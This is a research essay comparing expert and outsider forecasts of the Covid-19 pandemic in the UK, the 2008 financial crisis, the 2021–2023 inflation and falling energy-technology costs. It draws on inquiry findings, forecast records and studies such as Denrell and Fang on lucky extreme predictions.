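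One of the modellers, Professor Steven Riley of Imperial College London, did demand something like it. In a paper dated 9 March, apparently written for SAGE's modelling group and later obtained by Channel 4 News (2020), he argued that mitigation would lead to 1.7 million deaths and that Britain should switch to intense control, as Hong Kong and Italy had done. His advice looks very good in retrospect, but his number was probably much too high. If 80% of Britons had caught the virus and 11.8 in every 1,000 of them had died, the rate Imperial College later estimated, there would have been about 630,000 deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals would have added to that, though probably not another million. Even 630,000 deaths would have justified the same advice.

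### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, has reported twice on these matters. The first, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), covered preparedness before the pandemic. According to The Independent, she found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, that advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissent, and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. According to BBC News, her main criticism was of planning "for the wrong pandemic". These findings concern planning before the pandemic, so they are only indirect evidence about SAGE's meetings in March 2020.

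The second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), deals with SAGE directly and is less critical than the headlines suggested. Hallett concludes that SAGE worked well and needs no fundamental change. The report's criticisms are mostly about who attended its meetings and what reached ministers.

Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants, and Vallance accepted that there was a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the inquiry that the modelling group's advice was less robust because people from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it. But Riley, who dissented early, was also at Imperial College, so narrow recruitment cannot be the whole explanation for the delay.

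SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, told the inquiry that this could give ministers an impression of groupthink and too few options. SAGE had adopted the format because a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had asked for "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". One participant estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by at most two days. Cases that double every three and a half days grow by about half in that time. Hallett thought the delay worthwhile, since ministers faced with rival experts would probably have asked Whitty or Vallance whom to believe.

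John Edmunds, another modeller, gave the inquiry a different reason. He said the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". By guessing what ministers would accept, the advisers delayed work that ministers needed before they could seriously consider a lockdown.

The advice also drew on a narrow range of disciplines. SAGE had no remit to consider economic costs, and no equivalent body existed for economics. The Treasury produced no overall estimate of the cost of a lockdown or of avoiding one. Economists might have improved the decision, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they would have sped it up.

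Hallett recommends that the Government Office for Science keep a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, and that governments routinely publish technical advice and minutes during an emergency. She also recommends that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland be able to send representatives to SAGE from the start, and that minutes record how confident the group is and what drives the uncertainty. Of these measures, publication might have done the most to help outsiders correct SAGE. The first papers came out only on 20 March 2020, and the full minutes on 29 May, so few people outside could check the assumed doubling time while it still mattered. In its response, the UK Government (2026) pointed to changes it had made to its crisis structures after the first report.

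### The 23,000 deaths, and objections to the inquiry

The finding that received the most attention is that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), this figure comes from modelling that covers only England up to 1 July 2020 and assumes a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March instead of 23 March. In the model, this would have meant 48% fewer deaths in the first wave. As BBC News points out, the inquiry does not claim that deaths over the whole pandemic, about 227,000 in the UK, would have been lower by that amount.

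A rough check makes the 48% figure plausible. If infections double during a week, stopping them a week earlier roughly halves the wave. A 48% cut therefore implies that infections nearly doubled between 16 and 23 March. That is slower growth than before, presumably because the voluntary measures of 16 March were already having an effect. But in 2021 the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates, though earlier voluntary measures could still have saved many. Hallett thinks that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

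The date in the estimate also matters to who was at fault. SAGE changed its advice on 16 March. For Britain to lock down that day, the government would have had to go further than its scientists recommended, or the scientists would have had to reach their conclusion sooner. The inquiry criticised the scientists for part of the delay. It found that containment had failed by 12 March, and that Whitty, who did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon it, preferred to wait until WHO recognised a pandemic. It called this "the wrong approach". Vallance has admitted that the scientists were "wrong" to think they could use restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

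Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser in 2020, thinks the inquiry was too lenient on the scientists. In a statement reported by BBC News, he accused it of "rewriting history" and said experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions early that year. The minutes support him on suppression and the speed of spread. But he is hardly neutral, since the report says he contributed to a culture of fear and distrust in Downing Street. He declined to respond to its findings before publication.

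In SAGE's defence, a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had presented a convincing alternative to it, and that critics often misunderstood its role, which was to advise rather than decide. The second point is fair, but it does not excuse errors in the advice itself. The first is harder to answer, because an inquiry can compare SAGE with an ideal committee but cannot establish how a different committee would have performed in March 2020.

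### Outsiders who warned and outsiders who reassured

Several outsiders called for action before the British government took it. On 27 February 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged readers to prepare in *Seeing the Smoke*, arguing that most people were waiting for others to look worried first. On 10 March, Tomas Pueyo, who worked for an online education company, published *Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now*, which tens of millions of people read.

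Pueyo showed readers how to estimate hidden infections from deaths. If 1% of infected people die, one death implies about 100 infections at the time that person caught the virus, some 17 days earlier. If infections double every 6.2 days, they grow about eightfold in 17 days (rounding up), so one death implies about 800 current infections. Britain had reported 10 deaths by 12 March, which gives about 8,000 infections. That day, Vallance told the public that Britain probably had between 5,000 and 10,000.

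So Pueyo, an outsider, and the government's scientists made similar estimates of the epidemic's size. Both also assumed that infections were doubling more slowly than they were. With a doubling time of three and a half days, Pueyo's method would have given nearly 30,000 infections. He differed from the advisers mainly on what to do. He concluded that every day of delay was harmful and that governments should act at once, while SAGE was still planning to phase measures in. His essay is good evidence that someone using public data could give better advice than SAGE, though it does little to show that he was a better forecaster.

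Skilled forecasting did not guarantee an early warning either. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), recalls that on 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 confirmed cases worldwide a month later. The count passed 200,000 a day or two before the deadline. Their Brier score on that one question was about 0.94, close to the worst possible. Alexander argues that the people who did well often made no bold forecast, but saw that a disaster was possible and that preparing would take little money or effort.

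Other outsiders confidently underestimated the death toll. On 16 March, Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, predicted in an essay for the Hoover Institution that about 500 Americans would die. He argued that people would adapt and the virus would weaken. He later called the figure an error and raised it to 5,000. The United States passed 500 deaths before the end of March and 5,000 in early April.

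Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, noticed in February 2020 that the growth in Chinese deaths was slowing. He predicted that China would end with about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. By mid-March it had reported 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, and newspapers credited him with a correct prediction. He then said he would be surprised if Israel had more than ten deaths, and it had more by the end of March. On 25 July he wrote that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks" with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. Reported deaths passed 170,000 within those four weeks and reached about 337,000 by the end of the year.

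Levitt projected the course of an epidemic from the way its curve flattened. This worked in China, where the government kept very strict controls until the outbreak was nearly over. It failed where the flattening depended on restrictions that people would later relax. An epidemiologist would have asked why the curve was flattening. A journalist in March 2020 who judged Levitt on his track record, as Goldman advises novices to do, would have had only his striking success in China to go on.

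John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine and epidemiology, was an established expert who dissented from his own field. In *A fiasco in the making?*, published by the health news site STAT on 17 March 2020, he warned that governments were taking drastic measures without knowing how many people had the virus. As an illustration, he calculated that if 1% of Americans caught it and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths.

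Like Imperial College's 2 million, this figure was conditional, not a plain forecast. But it depended mostly on the assumption that 1% of Americans would be infected, and Ioannidis gave little reason for that. Even if the true fatality rate was as high as 1%, the 337,000 deaths of 2020 imply that at least 10% of Americans caught the virus that year, ten times his assumption.

Ioannidis's request for random testing was good advice, but the first attempt to provide it, which he helped run in Santa Clara County, California, in April, shows how hard this was. The team tested 3,330 people for antibodies, and 50 tests came back positive. They inferred that 50 to 85 times as many people had caught the virus as official counts showed, and that only 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected died. Critics objected that false positives could explain the result, the kind of weakness Ioannidis had spent much of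 his career warning other scientists about. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.5% but is also compatible with 1.5%. At 1.5%, all 50 positives could have been false.

Listening to dissenters can also lead a government to a worse decision. Hallett describes a meeting on 20 September 2020 at which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, heard from "dissenting scientists" and from Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Johnson did not impose a short lockdown that month. In the inquiry's view, one could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe. It is unclear how far the meeting influenced him.

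### Why these cases give no success rate

Case histories are most useful for testing explanations of a particular failure. The minutes of 13 March show that SAGE's data were up to a week old, and Edmunds's evidence shows that modellers held back because of politics. Riley's paper rules out the excuse that no expert could have known better. But the records do not show how many days of delay each cause added. They also vary in reliability, because SAGE wrote its minutes before anyone knew the outcome, while witnesses at the inquiry spoke three years later and had reputations to defend.

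Case histories cannot show how often outsiders are right, because people write more about the ones who were, including those who were merely lucky. Suppose 100 outsiders challenge an official view and 10 are correct. Historians write about all 10, but only about the 2 of the other 90 whose mistakes were especially embarrassing. A reader of all 12 histories will conclude that outsiders are right 83% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The same selection can make experts look worse than they are, because governments don't hold public inquiries into outbreaks that specialists handled well.

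Checking every letter WHO received in 2020 that disputed its guidance, including those from people promoting useless drugs, might give a fair estimate of how often such critics were right.

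## Forecast records, transcripts and personal investments around financial crises

Economics has the kind of complete forecast record that is missing for the pandemic's critics. Since 1989, the firm Consensus Economics has collected growth forecasts from banks and research groups, monthly in most countries, and has kept them all, including those that proved inaccurate.

### How often economists forecast recessions

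Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used these forecasts in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2001), which covers 1989 to 1998. He counted 60 recessions, found that economists had forecast two of them a year ahead, and called their record of failure "virtually unblemished".

An, Jalles and Loungani extended the work to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, a base rate of about 12%. The table shows how the average private forecast did.

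| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (out of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In forecasts made in April of the year before the one being forecast, the economists made 156 mistakes (148 missed recessions and 8 false alarms). Someone who never forecast a recession would have made 153. The five recessions they forecast correctly all came between 2008 and 2014, when economies such as Greece and Portugal shrank for several years running and another year of contraction was easier to predict.

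This way of counting is a little unfair to the economists. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The published forecast would be the average, growth of 1.5%, which shows no recession even though the economist sees a serious risk of one. But economists apparently saw little extra risk a year ahead, because their early forecasts for recession years were very close to their forecasts for all years. The forecasts began to diverge only around the middle of the year before the recession.

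Forecasts then fell faster. Economists cut them by about 1 point between April and October of the year before, by 2.8 points over the next six months, and by 1.6 points over the six months after that. Hindsight makes these reactions seem slower than they were, because most of the news in a recession year is bad and even an ideal forecaster would lower the forecast step by step.

A better test uses all years and checks whether one forecast revision predicts the next. It should not, because forecasters who expect to cut a forecast again later should cut it now. But when economists cut a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. For IMF forecasts, the further cut was 0.21 points. An and colleagues found no significant delay of this kind in recession years, but their estimate is imprecise because there were so few recessions.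 Economists seem to update too slowly in ordinary times and faster once a recession is visible.

A strong prior expectation that growth will be near normal can explain why economists missed both recessions and booms. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Reputational herding is another possible reason for the missed recessions, since wrongly forecasting one may hurt an economist's reputation more than missing one along with everybody else, but it can't explain the missed booms. Private and IMF economists also did about equally badly, missing 148 and 147 recessions a year ahead, although their employers reward them differently.

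The IMF's record looks worse in a wider count by the economist Andrew Brigden (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). The IMF was forecasting fewer than a quarter of slumps by the spring of the year they happened, compared with more than half in the 63-country study. Brigden's count includes places such as Nauru, where forecasters have far less information.

These studies show that established experts could not forecast recessions a year ahead. None of them scored outsiders on the same recessions, so they don't show whether anyone else could.

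### What Federal Reserve officials said before the crisis

In January 2008, the average forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by nearly 3%. The committee that sets American interest rates publishes transcripts of its meetings about five years later, so historians can read how experts reasoned with each other before that miss.

*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) analysed these transcripts. House prices had peaked in 2006, and by mid-2007 defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had brought down several funds and lenders. Yet as late as December 2007 the committee showed surprisingly little recognition of a serious crisis, according to *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Economic Sociology, 2014), which summarises an earlier version of the study. On 11 December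 the chairman, Ben Bernanke, told his colleagues that he did not expect any major financial institution to come close to insolvency. Three months later, the investment bank Bear Stearns needed a government-backed rescue.

Officials knew about most of the separate problems but, as Fligstein put it in the abstract of a talk, could not connect the housing market, subprime lending and the securities that banks built from mortgages into one story. When house prices fell, more borrowers defaulted and the securities lost value. Since nobody could tell which banks held the worst ones, banks became afraid to lend to one another. Fligstein argues that standard macroeconomic theory made this chain hard to see because it gave officials no way to link such events.

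I would put more weight on what the transcripts record than on this explanation for it.

Economists trained in the same theory did see the danger, so the theory alone can't explain why the committee missed it. Members also knew that their words would become public after five years, and some may have kept worries to themselves. Still, the Federal Reserve had a recent precedent in the 1998 near-collapse of a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, which had threatened several large banks. According to VoxEU, only 12 of the 14,253 documents that the Federal Reserve published over the following decade mention it.

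### How the IMF missed it

Part of the IMF's job is to warn governments about such dangers. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined how the IMF did this between 2004 and 2007. As late as April 2007, the IMF's main message was optimistic. It praised the light regulation of American finance and encouraged countries such as Germany and Canada to aim for similar innovation and profits.

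Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007 IMF staff nevertheless called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable", and an internal task force praised the IMF's earlier work on the country as a model of good analysis. One member of the IMF's board objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets, but this had no effect on the IMF's advice. Iceland's three big banks failed in October 2008.

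The IMF did better where it had experience of crises. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, it built a system for rating how vulnerable emerging economies were. In September 2007, this system gave a medium or high rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme, though this is hard to judge without knowing how many countries got such a rating and then had no crisis. Some senior staff and board members suggested adding rich countries as early as 2003, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. When staff then ran the new version on data from 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. It was bound to do well because they had designed it after the crisis, but the result suggests that missing data was not the main obstacle to identifying the risks.

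The IMF's economists had a strong prior belief that crises happened in emerging economies, and they worked apart from the people who knew most about banks. An IMF publication on financial stability had described many of the relevant risks, but almost half of the economists in the departments that advised individual countries said they seldom or never used it. Understanding how a fall in house prices would affect banks, and how banks would then affect growth, required knowledge of both banking and macroeconomics, and the macroeconomists were close to being outsiders in banking.

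Some staff blamed incentives. Several senior people told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and others said that staff could not be frank with the governments that own the IMF. This supports the herding theory, though people interviewed after a disaster might rather say that they were afraid to speak than that they were wrong. In confidential sessions, staff told the board much the same as they told the public, so if many of them privately expected a crisis, they hid it from the board too. In July 2007 they even raised their growth forecast.

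### Did insiders know?

Many people believe that bankers knew the housing market would collapse and kept selling mortgage securities for the bonuses. Others think the bankers believed what they told their customers. We cannot tell from what the bankers said at work, because they had reasons to sound confident whether or not they were.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked instead at how these insiders bought and sold their own homes. A manager who expects house prices to crash has no professional reason to buy a bigger house or a second one, and stands to lose a lot of money by doing so. If the insiders expected a crash, they should have sold homes before it happened, or at least bought fewer than similar people who didn't expect one.

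The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, which means turning loans into securities. They compared these managers with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses, while the lawyers served as a sample of well-off people in general. Public records showed every home each person bought or sold.

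The managers did not sell early. Between 2004 and 2006, they sold their homes slightly less often than the analysts did. They also bought second or more expensive homes more often. In 2005, they made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. The managers sold somewhat more often from 2007 to 2009, but apparently mainly because some of them had lost their jobs.

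Measured against keeping the homes they started with, the managers' home trades between 2000 and 2010 did about 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than managers who bought them. This is probably the most informative result, because the public suspects the sellers of having known the crash was coming.

Cheng and colleagues checked several other explanations. The managers borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as the others, so they were not passing more of the risk to lenders. Their incomes had risen more than the analysts' had, which might explain some purchases. But managers who expected a crash should have spent less relative to their income than the others did, and the researchers found little sign of that. They could not see the managers' other investments, some of which may have been bets against housing.

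The study also does not rule out a narrower kind of dishonesty. A manager could know that a particular bundle of loans was bad, sell it anyway, and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. Emails released in lawsuits show people in the business calling their own products garbage. The home purchases are therefore good evidence that managers did not secretly expect a national crash, but they do not show that anyone sold these products honestly.

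Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, who knew housing but were outsiders to securitisation, did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. That would fit the idea that people close to a booming business absorb its optimism, but this is one comparison from a preliminary draft.

### Who warned, and on what grounds

The best-known warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. Most economists there thought that new financial products made the system safer by spreading risk. Rajan argued that managers' pay encouraged them to take more risk, especially when interest rates were low, and that this could push asset prices far from their real value. He warned that if confidence then failed, banks might stop lending to one another and set off a liquidity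 crisis, in which even sound institutions cannot raise cash.

The market for loans between banks seized up in August 2007, much as Rajan had described. His speech explained the mechanism very well, but it can't be scored as a forecast because he gave no date and called the danger a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The advice that followed from the speech, closer supervision and preparation for a shortage of cash, was right even if the probability was low.

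Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the conference that he found the paper's premise "largely misguided". The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website and did nothing more with it, even though he worked there and had very high standing as an economist. The evaluators heard several explanations for the inaction, most often that staff considered the danger unlikely, but also that other departments objected to Rajan taking the lead on finance.

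In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) searched for people who had foreseen the crisis. To be included, they had to have explained their reasoning, linked a housing crash to a wider recession, made the prediction themselves in public, and given some idea of timing. These criteria exclude vague pessimism and claims made afterwards.

Twelve people qualified. Eight worked or studied at universities or research institutes, including Robert Shiller of Yale, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and Wynne Godley of the Levy Economics Institute. A ninth, Kurt Richebächer, wrote an investment newsletter but had been chief economist of a large German bank. The other three were clearly outsiders: the stockbroker Peter Schiff, the investor Eric Janszen and the British commentator Fred Harrison, who in 2005 had predicted that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008. By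 this report's definitions, about three-quarters of those who predicted the crisis were established experts, most of them outside the mainstream of their field.

Bezemer argues that they shared a way of thinking based on accounting. Every deficit in an economy must have a matching surplus somewhere else. Suppose a government runs a deficit of 3% of national income and the country as a whole runs one of 6%. Households and firms must then be overspending by the other 3%, and if they borrow to do it, their debts grow every year. A model that tracks those debts will show trouble building up while growth still looks healthy. The models central banks relied on mostly left these debts out.

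The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* cites the institute's April 2007 prediction that American growth would slow "almost to zero" by some point in 2008. Output fell by 0.3% that year. This was a good forecast, and it came months before most forecasters changed their minds.

The accounting was no secret, however. In 2006, an IMF department found that America's external deficit closely followed the saving and investment of households and had little to do with the government's budget. The IMF still told the government to cut its budget deficit. Not everyone on the list depended on such models, either. Shiller was best known for comparing house prices with a long historical record, and Harrison relied on a supposed 18-year cycle in land prices.

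The larger weakness is that Bezemer started with people who had been right. Naked Capitalism's *Anticipating Financial Instability* (2009) acknowledges that markets always contain some permanent pessimists, but replies that the dissenters shared a method. Testing whether that method works would require finding everyone who used it and counting the crises they predicted that never came.

### Why one spectacular success can be a bad sign

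In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts. The forecasters with big wins against the consensus had the worst long-term records.

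Good forecasters seldom make extreme predictions, because extreme outcomes are rare and the evidence for them is usually weak. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to weak evidence often make such predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens.

Here is an invented example, with 100 forecasters and a crash in one year out of twenty.

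| | Careful forecasters | Excitable forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of predicting a crash before a crash year | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of predicting a crash before an ordinary year | 0.5% | 40% |
| People who are right when a crash comes | 4 | 10 |
| Mistakes per person over 100 years | 5 | 40 |

When the crash comes, 10 of the 14 people who predicted it are excitable forecasters, although this group makes up only a fifth of all forecasters and is wrong about eight times as often as the rest. A government that hires one of the 14 as an adviser will probably get someone who predicts a crash in two out of every five ordinary years.

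The forecasters' full records would show which warnings to take seriously. The chance of a crash rises from 5% to about 34% after a warning from a careful forecaster, but only to about 6% after one from an excitable forecaster.

Warnings can also be judged by how much harm the mistakes do. If a missed crash does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, each careful forecaster's mistakes over a century do as much harm as about 95 false alarms, compared with 88 for each excitable forecaster. Warning of a crash every year would also do only 95 false alarms' worth of harm. A body that cares mainly about disasters may therefore want to hear from people with poor average records, provided that precautions are cheap.

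Some of the people on Bezemer's list fit Denrell and Fang's description. Steve Keen, an Australian economist, also predicted that Australian house prices would fall by about 40%, but they dipped and then reached new highs. Schiff warned for years after 2008 of severe inflation that did not arrive that decade. But Denrell and Fang's newspaper forecasters gave numbers in a regular survey, while the people on Bezemer's list had to have published their reasoning. An adviser who can explain how a crisis would unfold gives a government reasoning to check as well as a forecast.

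### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Established economists openly disagreed before the next big surprise, the rise in inflation after the pandemic. In February 2021, the US government planned to spend another $1.9 trillion on pandemic relief. Summers pointed out in the *Washington Post* that the stimulus would come to about $150 billion a month, while the economy was producing only about $50 billion a month less than it could. He warned of inflation on a scale not seen in a generation. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, had similar worries. The Federal Reserve, Treasury secretary Janet Yellen and the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman expected any rise in inflation to be small or short-lived.

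In March 2021, the typical Federal Reserve official forecast inflation of 2.4% for that year and 2.0% for 2022. Inflation on the measure they were forecasting was above 5% in both years. The consumer price index, a slightly different measure, rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. In July 2022, Krugman admitted in a column that he had been wrong about inflation.

That March, Summers put the chance of a significant acceleration in inflation at only about one in three, though people remember him as having predicted it. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%. He was still much closer than officials who hardly considered the possibility, and a one-in-three chance was enough to justify a smaller stimulus if one accepted his view of the costs.

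Summers's next forecast was less accurate. In June 2022 he said that bringing inflation down would take something like five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. A year later, consumer price inflation had fallen to 3% and unemployment was 3.6%. Economists who had blamed blocked supply chains and energy prices for much of the inflation could fairly say that this was the outcome they expected, though it came later. But by then the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates from near zero to about 5%, so events did not test their original claim that inflation would fade by itself.

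A government could not have used professional standing to decide whom to believe about inflation in 2021, because both sides included highly regarded economists. Track records would not have helped much either. Summers had dismissed Rajan's warning in 2005, and many of those who predicted inflation in 2021 had wrongly predicted it after 2009. It was more useful to compare the size of the stimulus with the gap it was meant to fill, which officials could have done before the money went out.

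## Earlier technology shocks: scored cost forecasts and historical cases

Governments also need to know how quickly a new technology will become cheap, useful or dangerous. Cost forecasts are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare both specialists' predictions and a simple trend line with the actual price a few years later.

### Energy costs: specialists against trend lines

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, did this for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to split water. The specialists' forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask for a range as well as a best guess. The rival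 forecasts came from formulas that assume past rates of change will continue. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs falling by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law has them falling by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time total production to date doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 0.8³, or about 51% of where it started.

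The researchers compared both kinds of forecast, which looked at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' 90% ranges were much more likely to contain the real cost than the specialists' ranges. The formulas' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the real cost for five of the six.

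Six technologies is a small sample. A fair coin would land heads at least five times out of six about 11% of the time, and these technologies were not independent, since the same climate policies helped several of them. I have more trust in the finding that the specialists' ranges were too narrow, because the experts in the COVID-19 surveys had the same problem.

The errors were largest for solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

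| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

The average projection was therefore nearly four times too high by 2020, and even the most optimistic was more than two and a half times too high. The teams did not intend these projections as forecasts, but the projections informed climate policy. Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but the specialists who built them overrode it with limits on how fast solar power could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below those floors. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law alone was far more accurate than any of these projections.

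Surveys of specialists erred in the same direction. For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 solar experts about module prices in 2030. Only seven gave a better-than-even chance that any type of module would reach $0.30 per watt. Some modules sold for less than that by 2020, so the other eleven would get a Brier score of 0.25 or worse on that question. Experts expected truck battery prices to fall even more slowly. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that point to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

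Reputation may be part of the reason, since concern for it can influence experts but not formulas. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

Trend lines can also fail, as wind power shows. From 2014 to 2019, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%. Specialists surveyed in 2015 had expected a much smaller fall, even in a low-cost scenario that they thought had a 10% chance of being beaten. A trend line would have missed by about as much, because the learning rate was 35% to 46% over those five years, compared with 10% to 20% over the long run. For offshore wind, some studies had found costs rising before 2014, so a trend line would probably have pointed up. The specialists correctly expected a fall,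 although a less steep one, so knowledge of the field helped them predict a change that the past data did not show. Among them, the leading experts did better on offshore wind, and those with broad knowledge of the industry did better on onshore wind.

It also matters which technologies someone applies the formulas to. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies' inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power became more expensive. Gambhir (2021) reports that forecasts of nuclear costs have been too optimistic. An outsider who assumed in 1970 that nuclear power would follow a typical learning curve would have badly underestimated its later costs.

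The formulas are well tested for technologies that already have a record of improvement. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six of them on past data for 62 technologies, and Wright's law did best. Way and colleagues cite tests of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead, in which the errors were about as large as the method predicted. The databases used in such tests probably contain too few failures, because products that never sold have no long price history.

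For a new technology with no price history, specialists may be more useful for rating its design than for forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to vary from site to site. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. When they checked the method against past costs for wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with the actual costs. Costs fell for all three, so the method still needs a test on a technology whose costs did not fall.

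### Reviews of past technology forecasts

Most technology forecasts are about when something will exist, not what it will cost, and their success rates vary widely between reviews. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% or 39% of shorter ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) rated forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 as 76% accurate on average.

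Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30% of the forecast's length. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. If someone predicted in 1996 that a device would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because the device would have had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

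Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on defence technology, an army project and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged them and could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague and turned hedged ones ("it is possible, if...") into flat predictions. They did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, and they call this omission a profound limitation. The study also had no simple benchmark, such as a list of what laboratories were already working on. That list might have scored well, because precursors of some of the predicted weapons existed in the 1990s.

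In both reviews, forecasts about computing were among the most accurate. Kott and Perconti's figure was 87% for sensing, computing and communications, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright suggests that forecasters did better on computing because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

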